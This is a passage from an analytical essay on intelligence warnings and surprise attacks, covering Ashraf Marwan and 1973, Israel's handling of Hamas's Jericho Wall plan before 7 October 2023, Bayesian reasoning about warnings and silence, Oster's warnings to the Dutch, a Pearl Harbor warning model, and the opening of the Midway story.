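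If Marwan did know in August that the date was 6 October, he lied to the Mossad in September, and his defenders have no good explanation for that. The claim that he knew contradicts the chronology in the telegram, but the only source for that chronology is Marwan himself. An Egyptian or Syrian record of the August meetings would be much stronger evidence than either the claim or the telegram's chronology. The investigation is weaker where it calls the final warning vague, because the telegram lists the day, both fronts, the number of bridges and the depth of the advance.

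The Mossad made its case in a 2023 book of documents from its own archive, which defends Marwan as a genuine agent. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israeli Mossad Reveals Documents to Justify Failures of October War* cites Israeli observers who dismissed the book as an attempt to praise the agency and its former chief. The Mossad has as much interest in showing that Marwan was honest as Zeira had in showing that he betrayed Israel. Official Egypt also has an interest in showing that he deceived Israel, and Egyptian newspapers celebrated the 2025 investigation as proof of their intelligence service's genius. That makes Rashad's interview more surprising. He maintained that Marwan had not misled Israel about the date, because what Marwan told Zamir was true. But Rashad relied on the published telegram rather than Egyptian files, and he was speaking only about the final warning.

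Bar-Joseph argues against the double-agent theory at length in an academic article, *A Question of Loyalty*. His best argument is that Marwan's material did Egypt too much harm for Egypt to have been controlling him. From the beginning Marwan handed over the secrets an enemy would most want, whereas a planted agent would normally offer true but minor ones. Bar-Joseph also told Rabinovich that intelligence bodies had examined the question repeatedly, before and after the war, and had ruled out Egyptian control.

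The theory also has trouble explaining the concept. Egypt could have planted it through Marwan only if Egyptian leaders had been ready all along to fight without the new aircraft and missiles, but the ICGS article itself says that the Egyptian army fundamentally changed its plan in 1972. The documents Marwan delivered in 1971 were therefore accurate at the time, and Israel misled itself by relying on them for too long.

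Marwan's advice to publish the plan is even harder to explain as part of a deception, because Sadat was relying on surprise. An Egyptian agent might have given a late warning to protect his reputation, but he had no need to tell the head of the Mossad how Israel could stop the attack with a radio broadcast. On the present evidence, Marwan was probably a real spy for Israel, though not especially diligent in September 1973. His travels don't adequately explain his silence in the second half of that month.

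Gazit thought the damage was the same either way. Without Marwan, he said, Israel would have prepared a week earlier, when the first news of the Egyptian build-up arrived, but people assumed it could not be serious if Marwan had not reported it. "You are enslaved to him," he said of having such an agent. He probably exaggerated, because Aman had its own reasons for dismissing the build-up. But Meir used to ask what "Tzvika's friend" (Zamir's source, Marwan) had to say. On the afternoon before the war, Zeira held back an explicit warning of war on two fronts to hear from Marwan first.

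## How was Israel surprised in October 2023 when it already held Hamas's attack plan?

In 1973 Israel relied on an Egyptian war plan that Sadat had replaced, but in 2023 it had the right plan. For more than a year, Israeli intelligence had held Hamas's plan to break through the Gaza border barrier and overrun the army division guarding it. Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that has ruled Gaza since 2007, did almost exactly that on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages. The plan gave no date, and the officers who read it had concluded that Hamas could not carry it out.

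### The plan called Jericho Wall

Hamas titled the document "The Plan for Defeating the IDF Gaza Division" (the IDF is the Israeli army), and Israeli officials code-named it Jericho Wall. Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence agency, obtained it in 2022, according to the Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom (2024). Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* dates this to May 2022 and adds that Israel had found an earlier, vaguer version in 2018. Officials have not said how Israel got the plan.

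The New York Times reviewed a translation of Hamas's plan, about forty pages long, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted its account as *Israel knew Hamas’ attack plan more than a year ago*. The table compares the plan with the attack, using figures from the Israeli army's findings as the news agency JNS and the German broadcaster DW reported them.

| Element | In the plan | On 7 October |
|---|---|---|
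| Rockets | A barrage to drive soldiers into their bunkers | 3,889 rockets |
| Drones | Disable the cameras and automatic machine guns on the border | 57 drones |
| Crossing | Break through the barrier at 60 points | More than 60 attack routes |
| Transport | Paragliders, motorcycles and on foot | The same, with six paragliders |
| Main target | The Gaza Division's headquarters at Re'im | Hamas overran parts of the base |

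Many military and intelligence leaders saw the document, but Herzi Halevi, who became the army's chief of staff in January 2023, did not. He had previously headed Military Intelligence and the Southern Command, which covers Gaza, and says he first heard of the plan in late October 2023, after the war had begun. Ynetnews reports that Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, learned of the 2018 version that year. The Times could not establish whether he had seen the later one.

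### Why officers took it for an ambition

The Gaza Division's analysts understood Hamas's attack plan. In their 2022 assessment they wrote that Hamas had decided to plan a raid "unprecedented in its scope", which would begin with a deception and aim to overwhelm the division. They added that they could not yet tell whether Hamas had fully accepted the plan. The division called it a "compass", meaning that it described a goal that Hamas had not yet reached.

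Their caution about Hamas's intentions was reasonable. Raad Saad, the Hamas head of operations who drew up the plan, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza and bring Hamas down. He lost his post after quarrelling about it with Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza. Nobody could have learned from the plan whether Saad or Sinwar would prevail.

The analysts had less excuse for misjudging what Hamas could do. Officials thought it might get a few dozen fighters across the border, and the Southern Command's most extreme scenario for a surprise attack had several dozen crossing at six to eight points. Hamas's plan was far larger, and officers doubted it because of its size instead of revising the scenario. Handel's paradox applies here, because the plan seemed so absurd that Israel kept the border lightly guarded, which made the plan easier to carry out.

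Once officers had classed the plan as a long-term goal, they seldom returned to it. The army's Operations Directorate discussed it twice in 2022. That November, the Southern Command wrote a summary of about sixty pages on a conference about a future campaign. One page raised the possibility of a large assault above ground, which the summary called a "raid" rather than an "invasion".

Hamas had meanwhile come close to attacking. According to Ynetnews, wartime investigations and intelligence gathered in Gaza indicated at least two such occasions, around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023. Class FM's *Israel's army admits failures in staving off Oct. 7, 2023, Hamas attack*, which reposts an Associated Press report on the army's inquiry, gives three. Israeli intelligence noticed none of them at the time, so the officers who called the plan a compass did not know that Hamas had nearly used it.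 Egypt's preparations in the spring of 1973, by contrast, had led to an expensive false alarm.

### The analyst's emails

On 6 July 2023 a veteran analyst in Unit 8200 sent colleagues an email headed "Death in the Kibbutz at all Costs" (a kibbutz is a communal village). She described an exercise that two companies of the Nukhba, Hamas's commando force, had held at the end of May while senior commanders watched. The Jerusalem Post reports that the fighters used jeeps and motorcycles and practised shooting down aircraft, taking over a kibbutz, and taking over a military training base and killing all its cadets. They also used a verse from the Quran, about surprising the enemy through the gate, that opens the Jericho Wall document. The analyst concluded that the exercise matched the plan and that Hamas was building the capacity to carry it out.

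A colonel in the Gaza Division praised her work but called the scenario "totally imaginative". "In short, let's wait patiently," he wrote. She replied, "I utterly refute that the scenario is imaginary", and reminded her colleagues of 1973. Some of them supported her. According to Israel National News, the division itself described the exercise as another step towards the Jericho Wall plan.

Officers had doubted the plan because they thought Hamas lacked the ability to carry it out, and the analyst had brought them evidence that Hamas was acquiring that ability. The colonel was right that a rehearsal does not prove an army can succeed against real defences, but waiting made sense only if Israel could count on a clearer warning before an attack.

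In the July emails that The New York Times saw, she did not predict an imminent war or dispute the general view that Sinwar did not want one. She seems to have gone further in the autumn. IDA, an American research institute, quotes a message from late September or early October by a "Sergeant V" of Unit 8200, apparently the same analyst. V wrote that Hamas was determined to carry out its plan, that "It is no longer a plan only on paper", and that it was time to warn the nation. A lieutenant colonel replied to V's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Testimony to a later army panel suggests that only two or three junior non-commissioned officers in Military Intelligence insisted that Hamas could act on the plan.

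Other junior soldiers had noticed preparations. Lawfare describes reports from female border observers who, over the previous year, had seen Hamas working on ways to knock out cameras, using drones, vans and motorcycles, and practising attacks on tanks.

The Southern Command began to examine the plan more seriously in the last months before the attack. It set up "red teams", groups whose job is to argue against the prevailing view, and asked them whether Hamas was deterred. At the end of September, the teams largely agreed with the prevailing view that Sinwar was acting pragmatically and did not want an escalation. Their further conclusions were due in November.

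### The night of 6 to 7 October

On the evening of 5 October, Hamas fighters began activating Israeli SIM cards so that their phones would work on Israeli networks. They had activated forty-five by two hours before the attack. The Shin Bet, the domestic security agency responsible for spying on Hamas, saw this but dismissed it because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time the year before and no attack had followed. Connecticut Public's *What went wrong?* (2025), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, gives this explanation and a timeline from the agency's own inquiry.

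At 1 a.m. the Shin Bet reported that Hamas was making emergency preparations. It also saw signs of restraint and judged that Hamas did not want an escalation. At 3.03 it alerted the other security services and the National Security Council, which advises the prime minister, that fighters in several brigades were switching on the SIM cards. It said that, together with other signs, this "could point to Hamas offensive activity".

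Intelligence officers thought they had a better test than the SIM cards. In recent years the army and the Shin Bet had drawn up a list of signs that should precede a Nukhba raid. They expected the commandos to enter tunnels leading towards the border, where their ordinary phones would lose signal. According to Israel Hayom (2024), a Colonel A. asked that night whether this had happened, and both Unit 8200 and the Shin Bet told him the phones were still in range.

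That answer was accurate, but it could reassure him only if the commandos would carry their telephones and move through the tunnels before attacking. If Hamas suspected that Israel was tracking the telephones, it had good reason to avoid doing either. In 1941 American listeners made a similar mistake about the carrier Akagi, whose radio operators had stayed ashore in Japan.

At 4.30 a.m. Ronen Bar, the head of the Shin Bet, briefed his deputies on the worrying signs. The agency sent a team south to deal with a possible infiltration, but it was far too small for the attack that followed. The army had only a few companies along the border on the morning of the Simchat Torah holiday. The attack began at 6.29, almost three and a half hours after the Shin Bet's 3.03 message. A full alert then could hardly have brought large reinforcements to the border in time, but it could have put the soldiers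 already there at their posts.

There is now a political dispute over who failed to wake Netanyahu. Avi Gil, his military secretary at the time of the attack, gave an interview about that night in October 2026. Israel National News' *From 3:55 to 6:40 a.m* (2026) dates the first alert to 3.55 and Gil's call to Netanyahu to 6.29. The Jerusalem Post's *Between Benjamin Netanyahu and Bar, who is actually responsible for October 7* reports that the Shin Bet telephoned the prime minister's staff at 6.13 and that Gil decided not to wake him. Netanyahu maintains that Ronen Bar, then head of the Shin Bet, should have called him personally on a secure line. The Jerusalem Post's analyst calls the argument a sideshow. Waking Netanyahu sixteen minutes earlier would have changed little, but a decision at four in the morning might have made a difference.

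### The inquiries so far

The army published a summary of its investigation into itself on 27 February 2025, and the Shin Bet published the main findings of its own internal investigation five days later. FDD's *‘IDF Failed in its Mission to Protect Civilians’* (2025) quotes the army's conclusion that it "was not prepared for a large-scale surprise attack". *Investigation highlights Israeli intelligence failures in lead-up to Hamas’ October 7 attack*, by Izso and Tawfeeq for CNN, reports that the army blamed gaps in its understanding of Hamas's strategic goals and decision-making. The Shin Bet admitted that the massacre would not have happened if the agency had acted differently in the preceding years and on the night itself.

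The Shin Bet also blamed the government's policy of keeping Gaza calm, which let Hamas build up its forces with the help of money from Qatar. Israel Hayom (2025) reports that the agency denied having underestimated the enemy and said it had wanted to act against Hamas's leadership. This denial fits poorly with its admission that it had not treated the Jericho Wall plan as a threat to prepare for. The agency probably knew that Hamas was dangerous but underestimated this particular operation.

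In November 2025 a committee led by a retired general, Sami Turgeman, reviewed the quality of the army's investigations. It interviewed about eighty people and found, according to Israel National News, that nobody had adequately investigated the handling of Jericho Wall. The chief of staff then gave that task to another retired general, Roni Numa, whose panel can examine only the army. In July 2026, while the panel was still working, Numa said that Israel had failed to understand plans "placed at our doorstep" for nearly a decade.

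More claims about warnings appeared before the October 2026 election. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the head of Egyptian intelligence had warned Netanyahu before the attack. Ynet reports that Netanyahu called the recent coverage a false campaign and accused Bar of withholding a warning from the army. The Shin Bet's published timeline counts against that accusation because it shows the agency alerting the security branches at 3.03. Bar sued for defamation in October. He says in his suit that he repeatedly warned Netanyahu of a possible escalation in 2023 (Eichner, 2026, *Netanyahu hits back against ex-Shin Bet chief's lawsuit*). Gil has confirmed one warning of possible war, in July. These warnings were general, and a leader who believed them could still have been surprised by an invasion from Gaza.

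Israel still has no independent state inquiry with broad powers like the Agranat Commission, which Golda Meir's government set up within a month of the fighting in 1973. On 25 November 2026 the new parliament voted 65 to 50 for a bill to create one. According to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026), the vote was preliminary and the bill needs three more readings. Until a commission reports, much of the evidence comes from officials who have their own conduct to defend.

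### A fixed belief, or a successful deception?

Most accounts start with Israel's belief that Hamas was deterred. After eleven days of fighting in May 2021, Israeli officials concluded that Hamas had suffered heavy losses and would avoid another large war. The army's inquiry found that the officials thought Hamas was more interested in governing Gaza than in fighting. The belief resembled the "concept" of 1973. When the red teams challenged it about a week before the attack, they endorsed it. It also affected how Israel read the evidence the night before, when the Shin Bet saw preparations but still judged that Hamas did not want an escalation.

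Israel had less evidence for its belief about Hamas than for its concept of Egypt's intentions in 1973, when it had records of what Egypt's leaders had told one another. In 2023 it was inferring Sinwar's wishes mainly from his behaviour. Hamas had negotiated for permits that let Gazans work in Israel, and officials took this as a sign that it wanted quiet.

Hamas encouraged the mistake. The army's investigators found that Sinwar thought success depended on total surprise, Zitun reports in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*. Israel Hayom reports that after 2021 he talked indirectly with Israel about money and work permits while speeding up his preparations for war. Demonstrations at the border later turned out to be cover for planting explosives along the barrier. The Shin Bet accepts that Hamas fooled it into believing the group did not want all-out war, according to Dawn's *Israeli agency admits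 failure over Oct 7 raid* (2025).

It is hard to say how much of this was deception. Gaza needed the money and the wages whether or not Hamas planned to attack, so Sinwar could pursue both for their own sake and let the Israelis draw their own conclusions. Deception also explains only why Israel misjudged Hamas's intentions, since Hamas did little to hide its growing ability from Unit 8200, which followed the May exercise in enough detail to name the spectators.

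### Too few spies, or bad organisation?

Israel had very few human sources who could have reported a decision to attack. Gaza was closed off, which made recruiting difficult, and the Shin Bet says its network there was poor after Hamas uncovered a botched Israeli operation in 2018. Israel Hasson, a former deputy head of the agency, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Former Shin Bet deputy chief calls for October 7 inquiry*, "Three thousand people participated in this attack, and we had no concrete warning." Either Israel had hardly any sources among the participants, or most participants learned of the attack too late to report it.

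Intercepted communications did not fill the gap. The general staff saw Hamas's estimated 15,000 rockets as the main danger from Gaza and devoted most of its intelligence resources to them, which left less for watching Hamas's ground forces. Numa also criticises the reliance on technology in Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened* (2026), where he says he was shocked that some units thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and Gaza well. He did not say how much listening the army had given up, so his remark is better evidence of an attitude than of a particular missed message.

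The plan did not include a date. A good spy might have supplied one, but Marwan's case shows that even a source close to the president may report a date only hours before the attack. The Shin Bet attributes the timing of Hamas's attack to Israeli practices at the Al-Aqsa mosque compound, the treatment of Palestinian prisoners, and Hamas's perception that protests over the judiciary had weakened Israeli society. If that is right, the decision depended partly on events in 2023, so no source could have reported it when Israel obtained the plan in 2022.

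Israel already had the plan and a description of the rehearsal, so it did not need more spies to judge whether the plan was feasible. Turgeman's committee also found that in the year before the attack Hamas had improved its ability to hit observation posts with rockets and explosive drones and to breach the barrier, and that the army had not fully followed up these signs. The problem was that the evidence was scattered among people of different ranks. The analyst who had compared the exercise with the plan had no authority to order troops to the border. The chief of staff had that authority but had never heard of the plan.

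Some senior officers who reviewed the plan in the year before the attack did not know that Israel had found its core in 2018. A plan that an enemy has been developing for five years deserves more attention than one that appears once. People familiar with the Numa panel's discussions told Ynetnews that if commanders had known the plan's age, the Southern Command might have asked for more troops on the border and got them. It could have made that request without knowing the date of the attack.

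## How much should a warning, or a silence, from inside change the estimate of an attack?

Before asking for more troops on a border, as Israel's Southern Command might have done in 2023, a commander needs a rough idea of how likely an attack is and what the troops will cost. The commander can then use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to work out how far to revise the likelihood of attack when a report comes in. The CIA sponsored tests of the rule on intelligence problems. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick, an analyst who took part, singles out warning of attack as a problem the rule suits.

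The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something will happen with the chance that it won't. A 2 per cent chance is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The rule is then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if an attack is coming than if it is not.

### One warning, two warnings and one rumour heard twice

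In this invented example, the chance of an attack this week is 2 per cent, and the threatened state has a source in the enemy's ministry. The source sends a warning in 80 per cent of the weeks before an attack and in 5 per cent of other weeks. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 5, or 16. A warning therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 16, from 1:49 to 16:49, which is a chance of about 25 per cent.

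The figure is low, even for such a good source, because attacks are so rare that false warnings outnumber true ones. In 1,000 weeks like this one, an attack follows 20 times, and the source warns of 16 of them. It also gives a false warning in 5 per cent of the other 980 weeks, or 49 times. Only 16 of the 65 warnings are therefore true.

A second warning, from an independent source with the same record, multiplies the odds by 16 again, to 256 to 49, or a chance of about 84 per cent. But if both sources are repeating one rumour, the chance stays at 25 per cent. Real pairs of sources are often only partly independent, like the two Soviet agents in Berlin whose networks worked together. Finding out where each source heard the news can therefore be as useful as getting another report.

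The likelihood ratio also depends on what the enemy might be doing if it is not about to attack. Zlotnick gives the example of a large country that moves troops towards a small neighbour's border. The move would be strong evidence of invasion if the only alternative were ordinary peace. But by then threats and propaganda have usually ruled out ordinary peace, and the main alternative is a campaign of pressure, which would also involve moving troops. The ratio is then close to 1, and the analyst learns almost nothing from the move. Because Stalin believed an ultimatum was coming, reports of German divisions were likewise weak evidence to him of an attack.

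### Allowing for a planted story

Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the enemy is feeding the source a planted story, in which case the source warns half the time, whether or not an attack is coming. The chance of a warning before an attack is now 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50, or 71 per cent. In a week with no attack coming, it is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.50, or 18.5 per cent. The likelihood ratio falls from 16 to about 3.8, and one warning raises the chance of attack from 2 per cent to only about 7 per cent.

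Hearing a warning also raises the chance that the source's story is planted, from 30 per cent to about 77 per cent, because a source with a planted story warns far more often than an honest one.

Improving the source's access would help little. Even if an honest source would never miss an attack or give a false warning, the 30 per cent suspicion that this one is dishonest would limit the chance of attack after one warning to about 10 per cent. Clearing the source of suspicion, without improving its access, would bring that chance back to 25 per cent.

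Analysts can be too suspicious. Zlotnick observes that an analyst's opinion of a report's accuracy depends partly on whether the analyst already believes its conclusion. In 1962, an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to ship missiles to Cuba would also have doubted the refugees who said they had seen some. The 2 per cent starting figure in the example already accounts for an attack being unlikely, so an analyst who also marks down the warning for that reason is counting the same doubt twice.

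### When silence is reassuring

The source in the example is silent in 20 per cent of the weeks before an attack and in 95 per cent of other weeks. The likelihood ratio for silence is therefore about 0.21, so a silent week lowers the chance of attack from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

A channel that would never carry the plan is just as silent before an attack as at any other time. Its ratio is 1, so its silence should leave the estimate at 2 per cent. Japan's diplomatic telegrams in 1941 were almost this uninformative about the target. A reader who mistakes such a channel for the good source will lower the estimate to 0.4 per cent, almost five times too low. If three such channels were silent and the reader overrated them all, the reader would put the chance at about one in 5,000 without having learned anything. Two of Israel's leaders were falsely reassured in this way in 1973 by the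 silence of wiretaps that nobody had switched on.

Often the reader doesn't know whether the channel would carry the plan. If there is an even chance that it would, silence lowers the estimate from 2 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. So to judge a silence, the reader has to estimate how likely it is that the plan already exists, would pass through this channel and would be read in time. These are the first three of the six conditions.

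Silence should raise the estimate of an attack if the enemy usually talks freely but stops talking before attacking. Silence is then more likely when an attack is coming than when one isn't, so the likelihood ratio is above 1.

### When to act

A probability alone doesn't tell a government whether to mobilise. Let *p* be the chance of an attack, *C* the cost of mobilising and *L* the loss that mobilising would avert if the attack came. Mobilising costs *C* whatever happens and saves *L* with probability *p*, so it saves *p* × *L* on average. It is worth doing when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or in other words when:

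*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose full mobilisation costs 30 units and would avert a loss of 100. The government should then mobilise if the chance of attack is above 30 per cent. If cancelling leave and dispersing aircraft costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 20, the threshold for these precautions is 5 per cent.

| Evidence this week | Chance of attack | Cheap precautions | Full mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
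| Silence from the good source | 0.4% | No | No |
| Silence from a channel that would never carry the plan | 2% | No | No |
| One warning that may be a planted story | 7% | Yes | No |
| One warning, or two reports of one rumour | 25% | Yes | No |
| Two independent warnings | 84% | Yes | Yes |

After one warning, the cheap precautions save about 5 units on average and cost 1, while full mobilisation saves about 25 and costs 30. A government that has already taken the precautions should count only what mobilisation would add. Mobilising would avert 80 more units of loss if an attack came, and would cost 29 more. This raises the probability of attack needed to justify mobilising to about 36 per cent.

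A government that follows this rule will take precautions after every warning from the source, and three times out of four no attack will follow. The policy is still correct, because the precautions are a small burden. Leaders who wait for unambiguous warning in effect use a threshold close to 100 per cent, regardless of the harm from a missed attack or a false alarm. The US Army War College article on unambiguous warning argues that the category itself gives policymakers a false sense of security.

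The simple rule assumes that mobilising does not change the chance of an attack. The threshold should be lower if mobilising might deter the enemy, and higher if it might start a war that would not otherwise happen, as Stalin feared in 1941.

In his article "Surprise Despite Warning" (1980–81), Richard Betts found that most major wars since 1939 had begun with surprise attacks, although the victims had substantial evidence beforehand. He thought scholars had concentrated too much on collecting better intelligence and too little on the harder problem of getting leaders to respond to it. He also objected to treating surprise as all or nothing and to building theories on single cases. In his later book, he more bluntly blamed the disbelief of political leaders rather than a failure of intelligence services to warn.

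That diagnosis is hard to confirm, because a leader who hears one warning, accepts the figure of 25 per cent and decides it is too low to justify mobilising will look afterwards exactly like one who didn't believe the warning. Betts's account fits Stalin, who rejected reports outright and held back even simple precautions. It fits Israel in 1973 less well, because the main doubter was the head of military intelligence. Betts's point about degrees of surprise holds up better, since a leader who doubts a warning can still take precautions such as dispersing aircraft.

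### Oster's warnings to the Dutch

Hans Oster, a colonel in German military intelligence, repeatedly warned the Netherlands in 1939 and 1940 that Germany was about to invade. He passed his warnings to a close friend, Major Bert Sas, the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. According to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Hans Oster*, Oster had wanted since 1938 to assassinate Hitler and overthrow the regime.

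On 7 November 1939 Oster told Sas that Hitler had set the attack for 12 November. According to *Majoor Sas en kolonel Oster*, an article by the Dutch journalist Tigchelaar, Sas took the night train to The Hague and swore an oath to the prime minister and two other ministers that the invasion would begin on that date. They replied that they didn't believe a word of it, although a British source had given the same warning.

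The government still took precautions. DBNL's *Alle verloven in Nederland ingetrokken* reports that on 9 November the government cancelled all leave and recalled about 40,000 soldiers. The defence minister also ordered more than 5,000 hectares flooded in front of a defensive line, which forced about 2,000 people from their homes. These steps did much less harm than an invasion would, so ministers could reasonably take them while thinking that Sas was probably wrong.

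Hitler postponed the attack, and when 12 November passed quietly, Sas lost all credibility. The Dutch general staff had already begun to suspect that the Germans were using him to spread false information. In December he sent another date, which also passed without an attack. Grabo writes in *Strategic Warning* that Oster correctly reported nearly all of Hitler's plans to attack the Dutch, as well as the postponements. Hitler is said to have put off the western offensive twenty-nine times, often at the last minute.

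Postponement is common even in less erratic armies. Grabo cites a study of 162 operations for which the attacker had set a date. About 51 per cent began on schedule, 44 per cent began late and 5 per cent began early. Weather and administrative problems usually caused the delays. If these figures are typical, a source who could read all the attacker's orders would still name the wrong day about half the time.

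A missed date should therefore damage a source's reputation less than it usually does. Suppose a reader starts with a 30 per cent suspicion that the source is passing on planted stories, and that planted dates always pass without an attack while genuine ones do so 49 per cent of the time. One missed date should raise the suspicion to about 47 per cent. Three would raise it to about 78 per cent if the delays were independent, but they seldom are, because bad weather can put off the same attack several times. Similar caution was due in judging the fourteen dates that reached Stalin.

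Sas should have regained some trust in April 1940. On the 3rd he warned of an invasion of Denmark and Norway, which took place on the 9th. An enemy using him for deception would have had little reason to give away a real operation. But his telegram went astray in The Hague, and Tigchelaar says the foreign minister never saw it.

On 9 May Oster told Sas that the attack on the Netherlands was set for the next morning. Oster checked again that evening and found that nobody had cancelled the order. Sas telephoned The Hague on an open line to say that the attack would come at dawn, and a senior Dutch officer rang back to check. The Germans invaded on 10 May.

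Grabo says Oster gave this last date a week ahead, which differs from Tigchelaar's account. Both say the Dutch disregarded the final warnings, although Tigchelaar is obviously sympathetic to Sas. The Belgians had also received numerous warnings, but Grabo says they put their forces on general alert, so a run of false alarms makes disbelief more likely but not inevitable.

### Warnings that put off the attack they predict

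A correct warning can also look false because the attacker changes the date after a leak. Grabo points out that attackers have postponed operations, or brought them forward, only because they believed the enemy had learned the date. On 10 January 1940 a German military plane carrying the plans for the western offensive got lost in cloud and came down in Belgium. Stoddard, writing for the Warfare History Network, says that Hitler had meant to attack on 17 January and realised he would have to delay. The captured plans were genuine, and Sas confirmed this from Berlin, but the Dutch commander-in-chief thought they were a German trick. He seemed to be right when no attack came in January, but the capture of the plans was a reason for the delay.

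Such cases distort a source's record. In the earlier example, the source gave 65 warnings in 1,000 weeks, and attacks followed 16 of them. If the victim goes on alert after each warning, and the alert persuades the enemy to give up half of these attacks, only 8 will follow the 65 warnings. Anyone who judges the source by what happened next will conclude that a warning means a 12 per cent chance of attack instead of 25. They may then ignore the next warning and be unprepared if the enemy attacks. The Israeli alert of spring 1973 reduced Marwan's credibility, whether or not it helped to deter Egypt.

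A predicted date that passes without an attack is not always a success for the victim. Weather is a common cause of delay, so nobody should credit the Dutch flooding with the November postponement without evidence from the German side. It is fairer to judge a source by whether the plan existed when the source reported it, but confirming that usually requires a second source or a captured document.

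Zlotnick describes a related trap with public statements, which can affect the event the analyst is trying to predict. In 1962 President Kennedy warned several times that the United States would take a grave view of Soviet missiles in Cuba. He hoped the warnings would keep the missiles out, which is a reason to lower the odds that they would be sent. An analyst applying the rule mechanically would instead raise the odds, because Kennedy was likelier to give such warnings if missiles were on the way. A victim's own mobilisation may also change the enemy's decision. In such cases Zlotnick advises analysts to set the likelihood ratio aside and estimate the effect directly, by asking what the odds would be after the statement or mobilisation if they had been even before it.

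### A model of the ten days before Pearl Harbor

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) uses these methods to work out what an American naval analyst could have concluded from the radio silence of Japan's carriers. The model estimates which target the carriers are heading for and how urgently. It then projects their movement across a map of the Pacific in half-day steps, revises the estimates after each half-day of silence, and compares the downsides of an alert now with those of waiting.

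The model is meant to start from what American officials believed in November 1941. After the talks broke down and reports came in that Japanese forces were gathering, it puts the chance that the carriers' next target is Manila Bay at 85.5 per cent. The chance for Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, is 9.5 per cent, up from 6.2. A working listening station has an assumed 80 per cent chance of hearing nothing if the carriers are in home waters or on the open ocean. That chance is 50 per cent if they are near the possible targets, and 20 per cent if they are near China or Japan's central Pacific islands, where Americans expected a lot of radio traffic.

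Each silent half-day therefore makes an attack on Manila a little less likely and an attack on Oahu a little more likely. The silence was equally consistent with carriers crossing the open ocean and with carriers in port, which is how American analysts interpreted it. Even so, by 6 December the model gives only a 2.5 per cent chance of an attack on Oahu within a week, and Manila remains a much more likely target.

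The model nevertheless recommends an alert at Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack, because the assumed cost of an alert is so low. The model sets the loss from a surprise attack on Oahu at 1 and the cost of an alert there at 0.00001, so the simple rule for acting gives a threshold of one chance in 100,000.

The recommendation depends much more on that assumption than on the silence. The model's calculation for 27 November, at the start of the silence, already put the best moment for an Oahu alert thirteen half-days ahead, and the silence that followed did not change that. The paper acknowledges that its costs are based only on its authors' sense of history. An alert at Pearl Harbor meant lost training and worn-out patrol aircraft. On 5 December the model gives a half-per-cent chance of an attack within four days. Under the simple rule, that chance would not have justified an alert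 if the alert had cost 1 per cent of the loss.

The radio evidence in the model also came partly from Japan's deception. Blum and Paté-Cornell start by treating it as certain that the carriers were in the Sasebo and Kure area, where an American report of 26 November wrongly placed them. They then assume unbroken radio silence from the next day, leaving out the false Akagi signal of the 30th. They think a single stray signal would have made little lasting difference, and they acknowledge that an analyst cannot use their method to discover that the starting beliefs are wrong.

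The model can warn only of attacks that someone thought to include. Its list of Japanese objectives came from an Army study that did not mention Hawaii. The model also includes Oahu because other reports from the time cautioned that Japan might act "unpredictably".

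## When has reading an enemy's secrets prevented surprise, and what was different?

Six months after Pearl Harbor, American naval codebreakers worked out where and on what day Japan's carriers would strike next, and American carriers were waiting for them. The Battle of Midway is the best-known case in which access to an enemy's secrets prevented a surprise. Many historians also credit Richard Sorge's later reports with helping to save Moscow, and in 2022 American and British intelligence foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In 1981, however, the CIA had Poland's plans for martial law from an officer who had helped prepare them, but Washington was still surprised when the Polish government imposed it.

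### Midway

By the spring of 1942 the Americans could read a useful part of JN-25, the Japanese naval code they had been unable to read before Pearl Harbor. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the new commander of the Pacific Fleet, reported in late May that his stations picked up about 60 per cent of possible messages and decoded 40 per cent of those, or roughly a quarter of the total. That was enough to prevent surprise because these messages, unlike the diplomatic telegrams of 1941, passed between the officers preparing the attack on Midway.

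The Japanese used groups of letters for places on a grid of the Pacific, and the codebreakers reconstructed that grid, according to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025). The group AF appeared in March 1942, and American codebreakers in the Philippines soon identified it as Midway, an atoll some 1,300 miles north-west of Honolulu. United States Cryptologic History's *A Priceless Advantage*, another study by Parker, describes how the rest of the plan emerged in May.

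| May 1942 | What the Americans learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | Japan has formed a new striking force with four carriers, which will leave port on 21 May | Nimitz notes that the target may be Oahu |
| 13 | A Japanese ship wants charts of Hawaiian and Alaskan waters | Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, orders an emergency that gives Nimitz control of the Army's bombers in Hawaii |
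| 18 | The carriers will launch their aircraft fifty miles north-west of AF | Nimitz hurries two carrier groups back to Hawaii and moves his submarines |
| 22 | AF is short of water | Washington stops disputing that AF is Midway |
| 25 | The attacks will come on 3 June in the Aleutian Islands and 4 June at Midway | Nimitz adopts these dates over his staff's objections |
| 27 | Japan introduces a new cipher, which makes almost all later messages unreadable | Codebreakers search older messages for more details |

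American intelligence contained many false leads and mistakes. Two messages about anchorages at Truk, a Japanese base, led Washington to suspect a second striking force. Nimitz's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, briefly confused the main attack with a minor operation against Hawaii. On 15 May King's headquarters told Nimitz, in a message apparently written by the war planners, that the force about to leave Japan was bound for north-east Australia, New Caledonia and Fiji. Some people in Washington thought AF was Samoa, the American west coast or Hawaii itself.

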